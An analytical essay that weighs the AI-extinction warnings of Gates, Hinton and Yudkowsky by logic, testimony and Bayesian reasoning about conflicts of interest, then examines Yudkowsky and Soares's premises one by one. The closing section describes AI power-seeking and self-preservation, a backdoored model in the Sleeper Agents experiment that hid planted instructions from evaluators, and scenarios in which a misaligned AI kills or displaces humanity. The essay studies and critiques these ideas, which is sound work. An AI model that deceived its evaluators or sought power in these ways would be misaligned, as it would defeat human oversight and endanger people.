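# Judging the AI-risk warnings of Bill Gates, Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky by their arguments

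## The three speakers and what they warn of

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. The leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a person can. Superintelligence would go further, greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it yet, and people disagree about whether anyone could keep control of it.

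Bill Gates, Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky have all publicly warned that advanced AI could do vast harm, and Hinton and Yudkowsky say it could cause human extinction. Much of the response has been about the men themselves. Gates is a billionaire who co-founded Microsoft, Hinton is a scientist who spent ten years at Google, and Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer. The questions here are how far a reader can judge the warnings on their content alone, when a speaker's career, money or record is legitimate evidence about whether they are true, and what makes a warning checkable.

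### The speakers

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates told the incoming members of the US Congress in December 2026 that AI will soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks". He added, in a passage that *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes, that many jobs will vanish, some of them for good, and that waiting until the effect is much larger would be too late. Admirers and critics can each make use of the fact that Gates is rich, famous and a major philanthropist. He wrote that he had always wanted technology to move as fast as possible, but that with AI "my feelings are different". *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) cites the Axios journalist Ina Fried, who called the letter a rare case of Gates asking for specific US laws.

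Hinton warns that AI could exterminate humanity. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked him in November whether this might really happen, and he replied that there is "a significant chance of that". Current AI systems descend from his research on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many simple units. That work earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel, and of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought a startup he had spun out of the University of Toronto, and according to the Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton* profile he was a vice president there until 2023. According to Hemmadi (2023), Hinton said he left because he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it impacts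 Google", and that he had no wish to criticise the company. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Alpañés (2026) recalls that some people thought he was exaggerating, and writes that he now regrets his life's work to some extent.

Hinton has kept ties to the AI business since then. He joined the scientific advisory board of CuspAI, a British startup that uses AI to design new materials. *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI ‘godfathers’* (Kahn, 2025) dates the announcement to June 2024, the same month CuspAI raised $30 million. The company hopes to earn its income from licence fees and royalties. Kahn does not report whether Hinton receives a fee or shares. Hinton is also chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. According to The Logic's *Geoffrey Hinton* page, Google has given the University of Toronto $10 million for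 a new AI post in his name. On their face, these ties give Hinton more to gain from AI's success than from alarm about it.

Yudkowsky's warning is the starkest of the three. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement he co-wrote, holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". He and Nate Soares made the same case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 he had called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model, with no exception for governments or militaries. He has none of Hinton's academic standing. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical primer on the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky, calls him "self-educated" and describes a mailing list on superintelligence that he started in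 2001.

Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), describes as a nonprofit. The web page for MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an earlier posting of the co-written statement, has a donation link, so the institute, like the book, stands to gain when people take the warning seriously. Soares is MIRI's president, and IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reported that he no longer saves for old age because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade. Outsiders disagree sharply about Yudkowsky. Gyges's newsletter *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026) dismisses him as a writer of fan fiction, but also reproduces a March 2026 post in which Senator Bernie Sanders shows him in a video about questions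 put to "some of the leading AI experts".

### Four kinds of claim in one warning

Each warning combines different kinds of claims, which need to be judged differently. Some are factual claims about the present or past. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that nature offers "not many examples" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. Anyone can check that claim today by looking for examples. Gates's claim about disappearing jobs is a forecast, so present evidence can make it more or less probable but can't settle it.

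Value judgements are different, because two people could agree on every fact about AI, past and future, and still disagree about them. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* takes its headline from Hinton's remark about AI. One person might reject that judgement because they give more weight to new medicines, while another accepts it because they give more weight to the dangers. The last category is policy proposals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's proposal that the government must have independent evaluators to test AI models. Such a proposal depends on facts, forecasts and values, and also on the assumption that the measure would work.

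All four kinds turn up in what each man has said or signed.

| Speaker | Factual claim | Forecast | Value judgement | Policy proposal | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | New AI models make fewer mistakes | Many jobs will disappear | Some work should stay with humans | Developers should share safety evaluations before releasing a model | Gates; Marsano; Stan |
| Hinton | Less intelligent systems seldom control more intelligent ones | There is a significant chance that AI exterminates humanity | People might have been better off without AI | Independent evaluators should test models | Field; Kennedy; TechRadar; Ma |
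| Yudkowsky | At the board game Go, AI passed from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year | Superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone | The danger warrants a rapid response from governments | All countries should halt large training runs | Bensinger and colleagues; his 2023 call for a halt |

People often answer one part of a warning and believe they have dealt with the rest. Someone who thinks a worldwide halt is unenforceable has found a problem with Yudkowsky's proposal but has not answered his forecast. Likewise, someone persuaded that many jobs will disappear need not accept the tax rules that Gates wants in response.

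### Arguments, testimony and replies to the speaker

An argument consists of premises offered in support of a conclusion, and a reader can examine them no matter who states them. Testimony is a claim that a reader accepts, at least partly, because of who says it. Hinton's claim that in nature the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent is a premise in an argument. If it is true, and if superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people, then people should not count on controlling it. A reader who had never heard of Hinton could challenge this argument by finding counterexamples, or by denying that what holds among animals holds for machines.

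Hinton gives no calculation for his "significant chance", so a reader who accepts it on its own is relying on his judgement. Kennedy openly appeals to his authority when she asks why anyone would refuse to listen to a man who has devoted his life to the science of AI. Often the same sentence both gives an argument and appeals to the speaker's authority, and a listener may not notice which was persuasive.

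An ad hominem is a reply that addresses the speaker instead of the claim. It is a fallacy only when the speaker's traits do not bear on the claim. There are three common forms.

An abusive ad hominem attacks a person's character. Gyges's title is an example, since it would be no reason to doubt a premise about superintelligence even if it were accurate. Gyges also draws a narrower conclusion, that "these people shouldn't make policy", and a person's conduct is more relevant to that.

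The circumstantial form of ad hominem argument points to the speaker's interests or situation, as when a critic says that MIRI's staff warn about AI because warnings bring in donations. People who warn about AI use it too. At a public event in Toronto in 2025, Hinton told Nick Frosst, a former colleague who co-founded the AI company Cohere, that big AI companies "are like big oil companies" in resisting regulation, according to the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit. That may be the right explanation of why companies lobby, but it would be a poor answer to a company that had given a detailed reason why a particular rule would fail.

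The third form is "you too", or tu quoque, which means objecting that the speaker has done what he complains of. Hinton is an easy target. Alpañés recalls that Hinton used to explain his work on AI with a line from Robert Oppenheimer, who helped create the atomic bomb, about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". But how dangerous a machine is doesn't depend on who helped build it, so replying that Hinton has no business warning anybody doesn't show that his warning is wrong.

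A closely related mistake is the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Kleske traces the "intellectual DNA" of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to an internet subculture that, in his description, mixed probability theory with "apocalyptic prophecy". That history may be accurate, but it would be fallacious to conclude from it that the fear of AI is groundless. An admirer who trusts the fear because it arose among people devoted to clear thinking makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, is more careful, at least in how he frames the essay. He writes that the community's history matters now that its alumni "are asking for the public trust on AI". Relying on testimony requires trusting the speaker, so when people ask for that trust, their past may be evidence of whether they deserve it.

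### Five marks of a checkable claim

To judge a claim without relying on who made it, a reader needs the claim to be clear enough to check. A claim is checkable when a reader can say what evidence would count for or against it, and can go and look for that evidence. The five marks below test only how clear a claim is, which doesn't determine whether it is true.

1. Defined terms. Gates expects AI that is better than people "at most tasks", while Bensinger and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A machine could meet the first description and fall well short of the second, so evidence that one is near is not yet evidence that the other is. "Significant chance" has a similar trouble, since it might cover one chance in fifty or one in two.

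2. Stated premises. The speaker lays out the steps, so that a critic can say which one fails. Bensinger and colleagues do this with a list of key points that opens with the claim that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. Without such steps a critic can only reject the conclusion whole, and the discussion tends to drift back to the people having it.

3. Public evidence. Other people can inspect what the speaker relies on. Results of Go matches qualify, and a private impression from years inside a laboratory does not, however well founded it may be. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who shared the Toronto stage with Hinton, cited a particular safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A sceptical listener can look for that evaluation and decide whether it supports what he said.

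4. A prediction that rival views do not share. Christiano also told the audience that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster puts that risk at 50% and another at 1%. Three years without a takeover have a probability of 0.50 on the first view and 0.99 on the second, so they would favour the second by a factor of about two. That is real evidence, though far from a refutation. If both forecasters had said 1%, the quiet years would do nothing to separate them. Likewise, "AI will change the labour market" is something that almost everyone in the dispute already expects.

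5. A stated result that would change the speaker's mind. The fourth mark concerns what a claim implies, and this one concerns what the speaker has agreed to in advance. Gates could name an employment figure and a year at which he would withdraw his request for tax rules that favour hiring. Hinton could describe a demonstration of control over a smarter system that would lower his estimate. The commitment has to come first, because afterwards nearly any result can seem compatible with what someone said. Forecasts of extinction raise a special difficulty here, since if they come true nobody is left to score them. Whoever makes one has to supply earlier signs, things that should happen on the way if the forecast is right and should not happen if it is wrong.

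## When a speaker's background is evidence and when it is not

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky himself says that an argument should count the same whoever makes it. He imagines that Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives reasons, so Arthur sensibly judges the statements by who made them, and thinks Barry's is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. If both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, Barry has at most a slight advantage. Yudkowsky is self-taught, which gives him an obvious reason to like this conclusion but is no objection to his reasoning.

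The essay explains the effect with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the pavement is 90% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. This is screening off, where one piece of evidence adds nothing once another is fully known.

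Authority fits the same pattern. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who meet that evidence come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good evidence exists somewhere, and a reader who has the evidence in hand no longer needs the sign. Write H for the claim, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given some evidence E. Then:

P(H | argument, authority) = P(H | argument)

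This equation holds only if the argument includes everything that persuaded the expert and the reader can tell its good steps from its bad ones. If the expert has seen an experiment that she doesn't mention, her belief is still evidence of something the reader lacks. Technical arguments are "just impressive noises", as Yudkowsky puts it, to a reader who can't judge the steps.

Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone meets these conditions perfectly. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a reader can't tell from an argument what the speaker overlooked. Judging a step may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But when he caught a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he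 relied on the algebra rather than on Jaynes's authority.

### What a conflict of interest does to testimony

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a speaker's background can matter. Suppose a reader initially thinks H is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. To account for new evidence, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

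A disinterested expert has a 0.8 chance of asserting H if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. The ratio of these chances is 4, so the expert's assertion raises the odds of H from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 50%. Another speaker has a conflict of interest, which gives him a reason to assert H whether or not it is true. His chances of asserting it are 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. His ratio is only 1.5, mainly because he is three times as likely as the expert to assert H when it is false.

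| What the reader has | Chance of it if H is true | Chance of it if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert's word | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| An interested speaker's word | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The argument itself, fully checked | – | – | 3 | 43% |

The interested speaker's word still counts slightly in favour of H, since 27% is more than 20%. It would count against H only if he were more likely to assert H when it is false than when it is true, and a financial stake alone doesn't have that effect. Showing that a speaker profits from a warning therefore removes some of the support his word gave it, but doesn't show that the warning is false.

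Now suppose the reader obtains the argument behind the assertion, checks every step, and finds that it has a ratio of 3. The odds are then 3 to 4, so H is 43% likely, whoever made the assertion. A reader who had trusted the disinterested expert comes down from 50%, and one who had heard the interested speaker comes up from 27%. Multiplying the expert's 4 by the argument's 3, to reach 75%, would count the argument twice, because her confidence came from it. Her word was only a sign of good evidence, and the estimate falls from 50% to 43% because the evidence turned out to be a little weaker than the reader had inferred from her word.

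A reader can seldom check everything, though. Suppose the conclusion needs two independent premises, and the reader has checked one of them and puts it at 0.9. The other is too technical, so the reader takes it on trust, at 50% if the speaker is disinterested and 27% if he is not. The probability that both premises hold is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, in the one case and about 25% in the other. The speaker's background matters again, because of the premise that the reader didn't check. If the reader later manages to check that premise too, and puts it at 43%, the answer is 39% for both speakers. (The conclusion might also be true for some other reason, so these figures are minimums.)

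### Why readers rely on experts anyway

Most of what anyone believes rests on premises they haven't checked. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson may have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson couldn't do the research, judge it or perhaps even understand it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, particularly whether she has done the necessary work.

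Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured the lifespan of certain short-lived particles. Some fifty physicists spent about fifty person-years collecting the data, and teams then went through millions of photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. No one could have done the experiment alone, and the results would have been obsolete long before anyone who tried had finished.

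Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts, which means adopting the experts' conclusions without checking the reasons for them. He thinks people who insist on working everything out for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, a layperson may raise an objection but must let the experts decide whether it is any good.

He makes an exception for certain ad hominem replies. A layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert because she has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such replies matter less to the expert's peers, who can test her arguments and will find out if she is biased. The screening-off equation also implies that the speaker's motives add no evidence for a reader who can check the argument, but they are among the few things other readers can weigh. A voter could therefore fairly bring up Yudkowsky's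 income when judging a claim she has to take on trust, though the same remark could be a fallacy between two AI researchers discussing an argument both can follow.

Hardwig's case for deference applies less clearly to warnings about AI. He argues for deferring to experts whose long inquiry has made them less likely to be wrong, and part of the dispute over AI is whether anyone's inquiry into superintelligence has had that effect. He also grants that when experts are divided, laypeople have no method for deciding between them. They must suspend belief or, if they can't, decide on a basis that he admits is not rational.

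### Choosing between experts who disagree

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought laypeople could do better than that. His paper *Experts* (2001) lists five sources of evidence for choosing between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A reader who cannot judge the technical premises can still learn something from the arguments. If one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves her objections unanswered, she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman warns that this inference from how someone argues to how much they know is delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

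A second expert's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. In the worked example, a second disinterested expert who reached the same view independently would raise the probability of H from 50% to 80%. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says would leave it at 50%, and so would a thousand disciples. Yudkowsky has a movement around him, and members who simply took their view of AI from him add no support to it, while anyone who tried hard to refute his argument and failed does add some. Likewise, engineers who think AI is safe because their employer says so add no support to their employer's claim.

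To show why a speaker's interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone lied, and companies may have picked more promising drugs to study. Still, knowing who paid for a study would be useful to a patient who knew nothing else about it. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because counting experts won't reveal them. For example, researchers may habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding. Critics could suspect this both of people who study AI risk and of people who build AI.

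Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see who was right. Laypeople can therefore sometimes check a speaker's past predictions and use them as evidence, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines Yudkowsky's predictions in this way.

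Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, preferred questioning experts to trusting them. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives six questions to ask when someone argues that a claim is true because an expert said so:

- How credible is the speaker as an expert?
- Is she an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- What did she say that implies the claim?
- Is she personally reliable?
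- Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?
- Does she base it on evidence?

Bias is a sub-question under the speaker's credibility. In Walton's account, who has to prove what depends on the question asked. If a listener asks for the expert's evidence and gets no answer, the appeal to her expertise fails, but if he asks whether she is trustworthy, the appeal stands unless he can back up his doubt. So a reader may ask what Hinton's "significant chance" of extermination is based on, and give it less weight if no answer comes. Someone who suggests that Hinton says it for money needs some evidence for that.

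Even a well-supported doubt of this kind doesn't show that the speaker's claim is false. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red and the observer then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but the observer has lost a reason for thinking so, much as the reader in the worked example did on learning of the speaker's stake.

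Walton's main example is a statue of a youth, apparently ancient Greek, that the Getty Museum in California bought for seven million dollars in 1985. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, argued that no forger could have made it, because its surface had undergone a chemical change that takes centuries. In the 1990s Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced that change in a laboratory. Her result contradicted the premise on which his argument depended, so his motives and competence were irrelevant. The statue could still be genuine, and the museum's label gives its date as about 530 BC "or modern forgery".

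### Statements against interest

People tend to listen harder when a speaker says something that could hurt his own interests, and extending the worked example shows why. Suppose an executive gains if the public disbelieves H, perhaps because H implies that his product is dangerous. He has the same bias as the interested speaker, but in the opposite direction, so he denies H with a chance of 0.9 if it is false and 0.6 if it is true. He therefore admits H with a chance of 0.1 if it is false and 0.4 if it is true. His admission has a ratio of 4, the same as the disinterested expert's word, and raises the reader's probability for H from 20% to 50%. His denial would only have lowered it to 14%. The same bias makes his denials very weak evidence and his admissions informative. If his chance of a false admission were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be 20 and H would be 83% likely.

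Of the three speakers, Hinton comes closest to this case. His departure from Google and his remaining ties to the industry make it harder to explain his warning as salesmanship. But his warnings have also brought him attention, and a former employee risks less by speaking than a current one. More importantly, a statement against interest makes lying and wishful thinking less likely, but it does much less to rule out an honest mistake.

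Selection can also make an insider's admission weaker evidence. If fifty executives each have the chances just given and decide independently, the probability that at least one makes the admission is over 99% even if H is false. A newspaper reader who hears only that "an insider has spoken out" has therefore learned almost nothing. The reader would learn more from the number who spoke out, which would be around five if H is false and around twenty if it is true. The AI industry employs many thousands of people, so a single defector, however eminent, is weaker evidence than he seems, unless the reader had a reason to watch that person in particular before he spoke. Hinton's eminence gives some reason to have watched him.

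Yudkowsky's warning suits both his book and his institute, so it gains no extra credibility from being against his interests. His co-author Soares has stopped saving for old age, which will cost him money if he is wrong. That is decent evidence that he believes what he says, but not much evidence that he is right. Gates is a software billionaire who asks Congress to regulate AI. Whether that goes against his interests depends on what he owns and who would gain from the rules.

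### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. He then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused them of fraud. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) opens with his case and examines experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack expertise. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Someone who knows he is trespassing has a reason to be less confident in his view. Much like a conflict of interest, that reason concerns how he reached the view and is not direct evidence that the view is false.

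Many questions span several fields. To explain the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for instance, researchers need evidence from geology, climatology and oceanography as well as from fossils. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe is surely one of them. The answer depends on how training shapes an AI system, what companies will do under competition and how quickly governments can react, and nobody is an expert in all three.

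Experts who trespass on another field can defend themselves by saying that the field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks they are rarely entitled to any of these defences, and he spends most time on the claim about skills. In one experiment, researchers asked boys to shoot at an underwater target and first explained to some of them how water bends light. When the researchers changed the target's depth, those boys adjusted faster than the others, because the new task had the same underlying structure. But other researchers found that Brazilian children who did sums easily while selling corn in the street failed at similar sums on paper in school. An expert who moves to a new field often can't tell whether his skills carry over, because he lacks the knowledge that would reveal his mistakes.

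Hinton is an expert on how neural networks learn, so readers who can't check his claims about that have good reason to give them weight. His claim about intelligence and control in nature is about biology, where he has no special expertise. His judgement that there is a significant chance of extermination draws on both subjects and on politics, so it deserves less deference than his views on neural networks. His Nobel Prize doesn't change this, since Linus Pauling won two and still promoted high doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment without good evidence.

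Gates's inside knowledge of the software business is relevant to how fast companies will adopt AI. Labour economists are better placed to judge whether the lost jobs will come back, and tax specialists to judge whether a tax rule would help. Ballantyne says that collaboration can give people something like a right to answer questions outside their own field, because a colleague who knows that field can tell whether an answer holds up. This suggests checking whether Gates worked out his proposals with such specialists.

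Yudkowsky is the difficult case. His lack of a degree doesn't settle anything under Ballantyne's definition, which depends on evidence and skill, not credentials. An admirer could say that Yudkowsky has been thinking about superintelligence since at least 2001, so this is his field and the newcomers are trespassing. A critic could reply with Ballantyne's remark that astrologers have evidence and skills that Ballantyne himself lacks, but no reliable method of finding things out. To decide between them, a reader would have to look at what Yudkowsky's methods have produced.

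The same standard applies to people who reject the warnings. An economist or software engineer who is certain that AI poses no serious danger is also giving a confident answer to a hybridized question. Ballantyne's argument therefore favours less confidence on both sides. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are somewhat more lenient towards trespassers. They think relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that the trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer.

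### Can lay readers judge the arguments at all?

All of this assumes that readers know which premises they can check, and they may not. In 2024, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that popular cranks often beat experts in debate. Cranks get more practice at persuading the public, and their listeners wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who checks only part of it may miss the flaw.

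This is a strong objection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader finds a certain kind of technical argument convincing 70% of the time when its conclusion is true and 50% of the time when it is false. Being convinced then has a ratio of 1.4 and raises the reader's probability that the conclusion is true from 20% to 26%. That is slightly weaker evidence than the interested speaker's word alone, and far weaker than a disinterested expert's. The fully checked argument had a ratio of 3 only because the example assumed a reader who made no mistakes.

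Huemer (2005) concludes in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that laypeople usually do better to accept the experts' conclusions, or to give up on finding the answer, than to weigh the evidence themselves. Grundmann argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject.

But choosing whom to defer to may be just as hard. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that using any of Goldman's five sources in a serious dispute takes expertise. To know whether experts agree too readily, for example, a reader would need to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Dissenters can also usually find someone with credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of campaigns to cast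 doubt on established science. Each side can also accuse the other of having an interest in the outcome. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists depend on grants, and the scientists can point to the sceptics' own funding. Similarly, one side of the AI dispute says that MIRI depends on public alarm, while the other says that AI companies need the public to feel reassured. Levy thinks people use Goldman's sources mainly to extend trust they already have, so the sources are of little help to someone who starts out trusting the wrong people.

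Yudkowsky replied to an early critic of his essay that people usually err in the other direction, giving authority too much weight even where they can partly evaluate the arguments. He added that experts themselves follow the herd and overlook errors in mathematics. He agreed that nobody should believe a non-expert's plausible words over mathematics they can't follow. The 2024 commenter thinks much of the public now trusts experts too little. Neither offers measurements, so it is hard to say who is right about the typical reader.

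Another reply is that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and Mizrahi cites evidence for this in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. This is a reason to defer less confidently, but it doesn't make anyone better at reading technical papers. Huemer's other option, giving up on the answer, is difficult when a decision is due. A legislator who has no opinion about AI risk still has to vote on Gates's proposals, and voting against them isn't neutral.

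The most convincing reply is that some parts of an argument are harder to assess than others. Goldman distinguishes statements that only a specialist can assess from statements that outsiders can assess too, and most warnings about AI contain both. Levy himself concedes in a footnote that choosing between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer from scratch, since a reader can start from whatever both sides accept. A reader with no training in machine learning can test Hinton's claim about nature, or ask whether Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow if his premises were true. But that reader will have to ask several researchers whether the premises are right about how AI systems learn, preferably researchers who have different employers and did not learn their views from one another.

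## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas). The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thought the only question that matters about such a book is whether its claim is correct.

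Readers can take that question one premise at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares make much of their case through parables, and one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. MIRI makes nearly the same case without the stories in its essay *The Problem*. Between them, the book and the essay rely on five premises:

1. AI can become far more capable than any human.
2. An AI that capable will pursue goals persistently.
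3. Present training methods will not give it the goals its developers intended.
4. An AI with that much power and the wrong goals would kill everyone.
5. Developers would get no second attempt, because the first serious failure would be fatal.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. Anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them or have some doubt about several.

### The support for each premise

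Most of the support for the first premise is observation. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI also points out that a company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could enlarge the human brain only as far as the birth canal allowed. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately what worked, which isn't possible with something like a war. The claim that AI will surpass people at everything is therefore a forecast, as is MIRI's expectation that AI will speed up AI research in a self-reinforcing loop.

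But few of the book's informed critics attack this premise. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, describes a thriving field of AI safety researchers who broadly agree that AI will soon match or exceed human intelligence if progress continues at its current rate. Many of them still reject MIRI's outlook. Collier also notes that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells a story that bloggers and researchers worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008.

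On the second premise, MIRI says an AI shows goal-oriented behaviour if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has desires or feelings. Its example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans whenever the opponent blocks them. MIRI's main argument is that long, complicated projects require this persistence and flexibility, so companies that want AI to complete such projects are asking for goal-oriented AI whether they realise it or not. MIRI also observes that OpenAI's o1 model planned further ahead and acted more tenaciously than earlier models.

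The Stockfish analogy is limited because the program pursues its goal only on the board and has never tried to stop anyone from closing it. MIRI's argument requires an AI that is also persistent in its dealings with the people around it. MIRI expects this because an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking and review it as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. They say its conclusion holds under certain assumptions. The argument has to assume, among other things, that the AI's goals extend beyond its immediate task.

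Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Developers choose a learning procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections until its outputs score well. They don't write the network's behaviour line by line, so MIRI describes modern AI as "grown" rather than designed. Hinton made the same point on the television programme *60 Minutes*, saying that people designed the learning algorithm but don't really understand how the resulting networks do things. MIRI also quotes Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of networks, calling it "absolutely ridiculous" to infer from progress in his field that the problem is under control.

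These observations show that developers can't tell what goals an AI has, but not that the goals are wrong. To argue that they will be, MIRI uses an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, yet it left people with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave an AI with similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which will lead it away from that goal as it grows more capable.

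MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful AI to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the AI at all. It considers inner alignment more fundamental because developers can train and test only behaviour. It cites "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training and the AI kept them secret when evaluated. The experiment is evidence that tests can miss a hidden aim. But the researchers planted the aim deliberately, so the result gives little indication of how often ordinary training would produce one.

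OpenAI also gave MIRI's argument some support in July 2023, when it wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". This admission went against OpenAI's interest, so it is more informative than the same sentence from MIRI would be. But OpenAI was announcing a new team to solve the problem, and it is normal to describe a problem as hard when introducing such a team. Ten months later, after a wave of resignations, OpenAI disbanded the team.

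To support the fourth premise, MIRI gives three reasons why an AI with the wrong goals might kill people without hating them. It could take the matter and energy people need and use them for something else. It could remove people as rivals, since they built one superintelligence and could build another. Or its factories could make the Earth too hot or too polluted to live on. MIRI rejects the hope that AI would keep people around to trade with, pointing out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

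MIRI explains how an AI could win by asking readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, doing about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that technology wouldn't advance at that rate, because experiments take time, but it expects a fast thinker to plan better, simulate more and work with tiny machines or engineered microbes that can be tested quickly. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the premise is a forecast, supported by analogies with chess, horses and a modern army fighting a medieval one.

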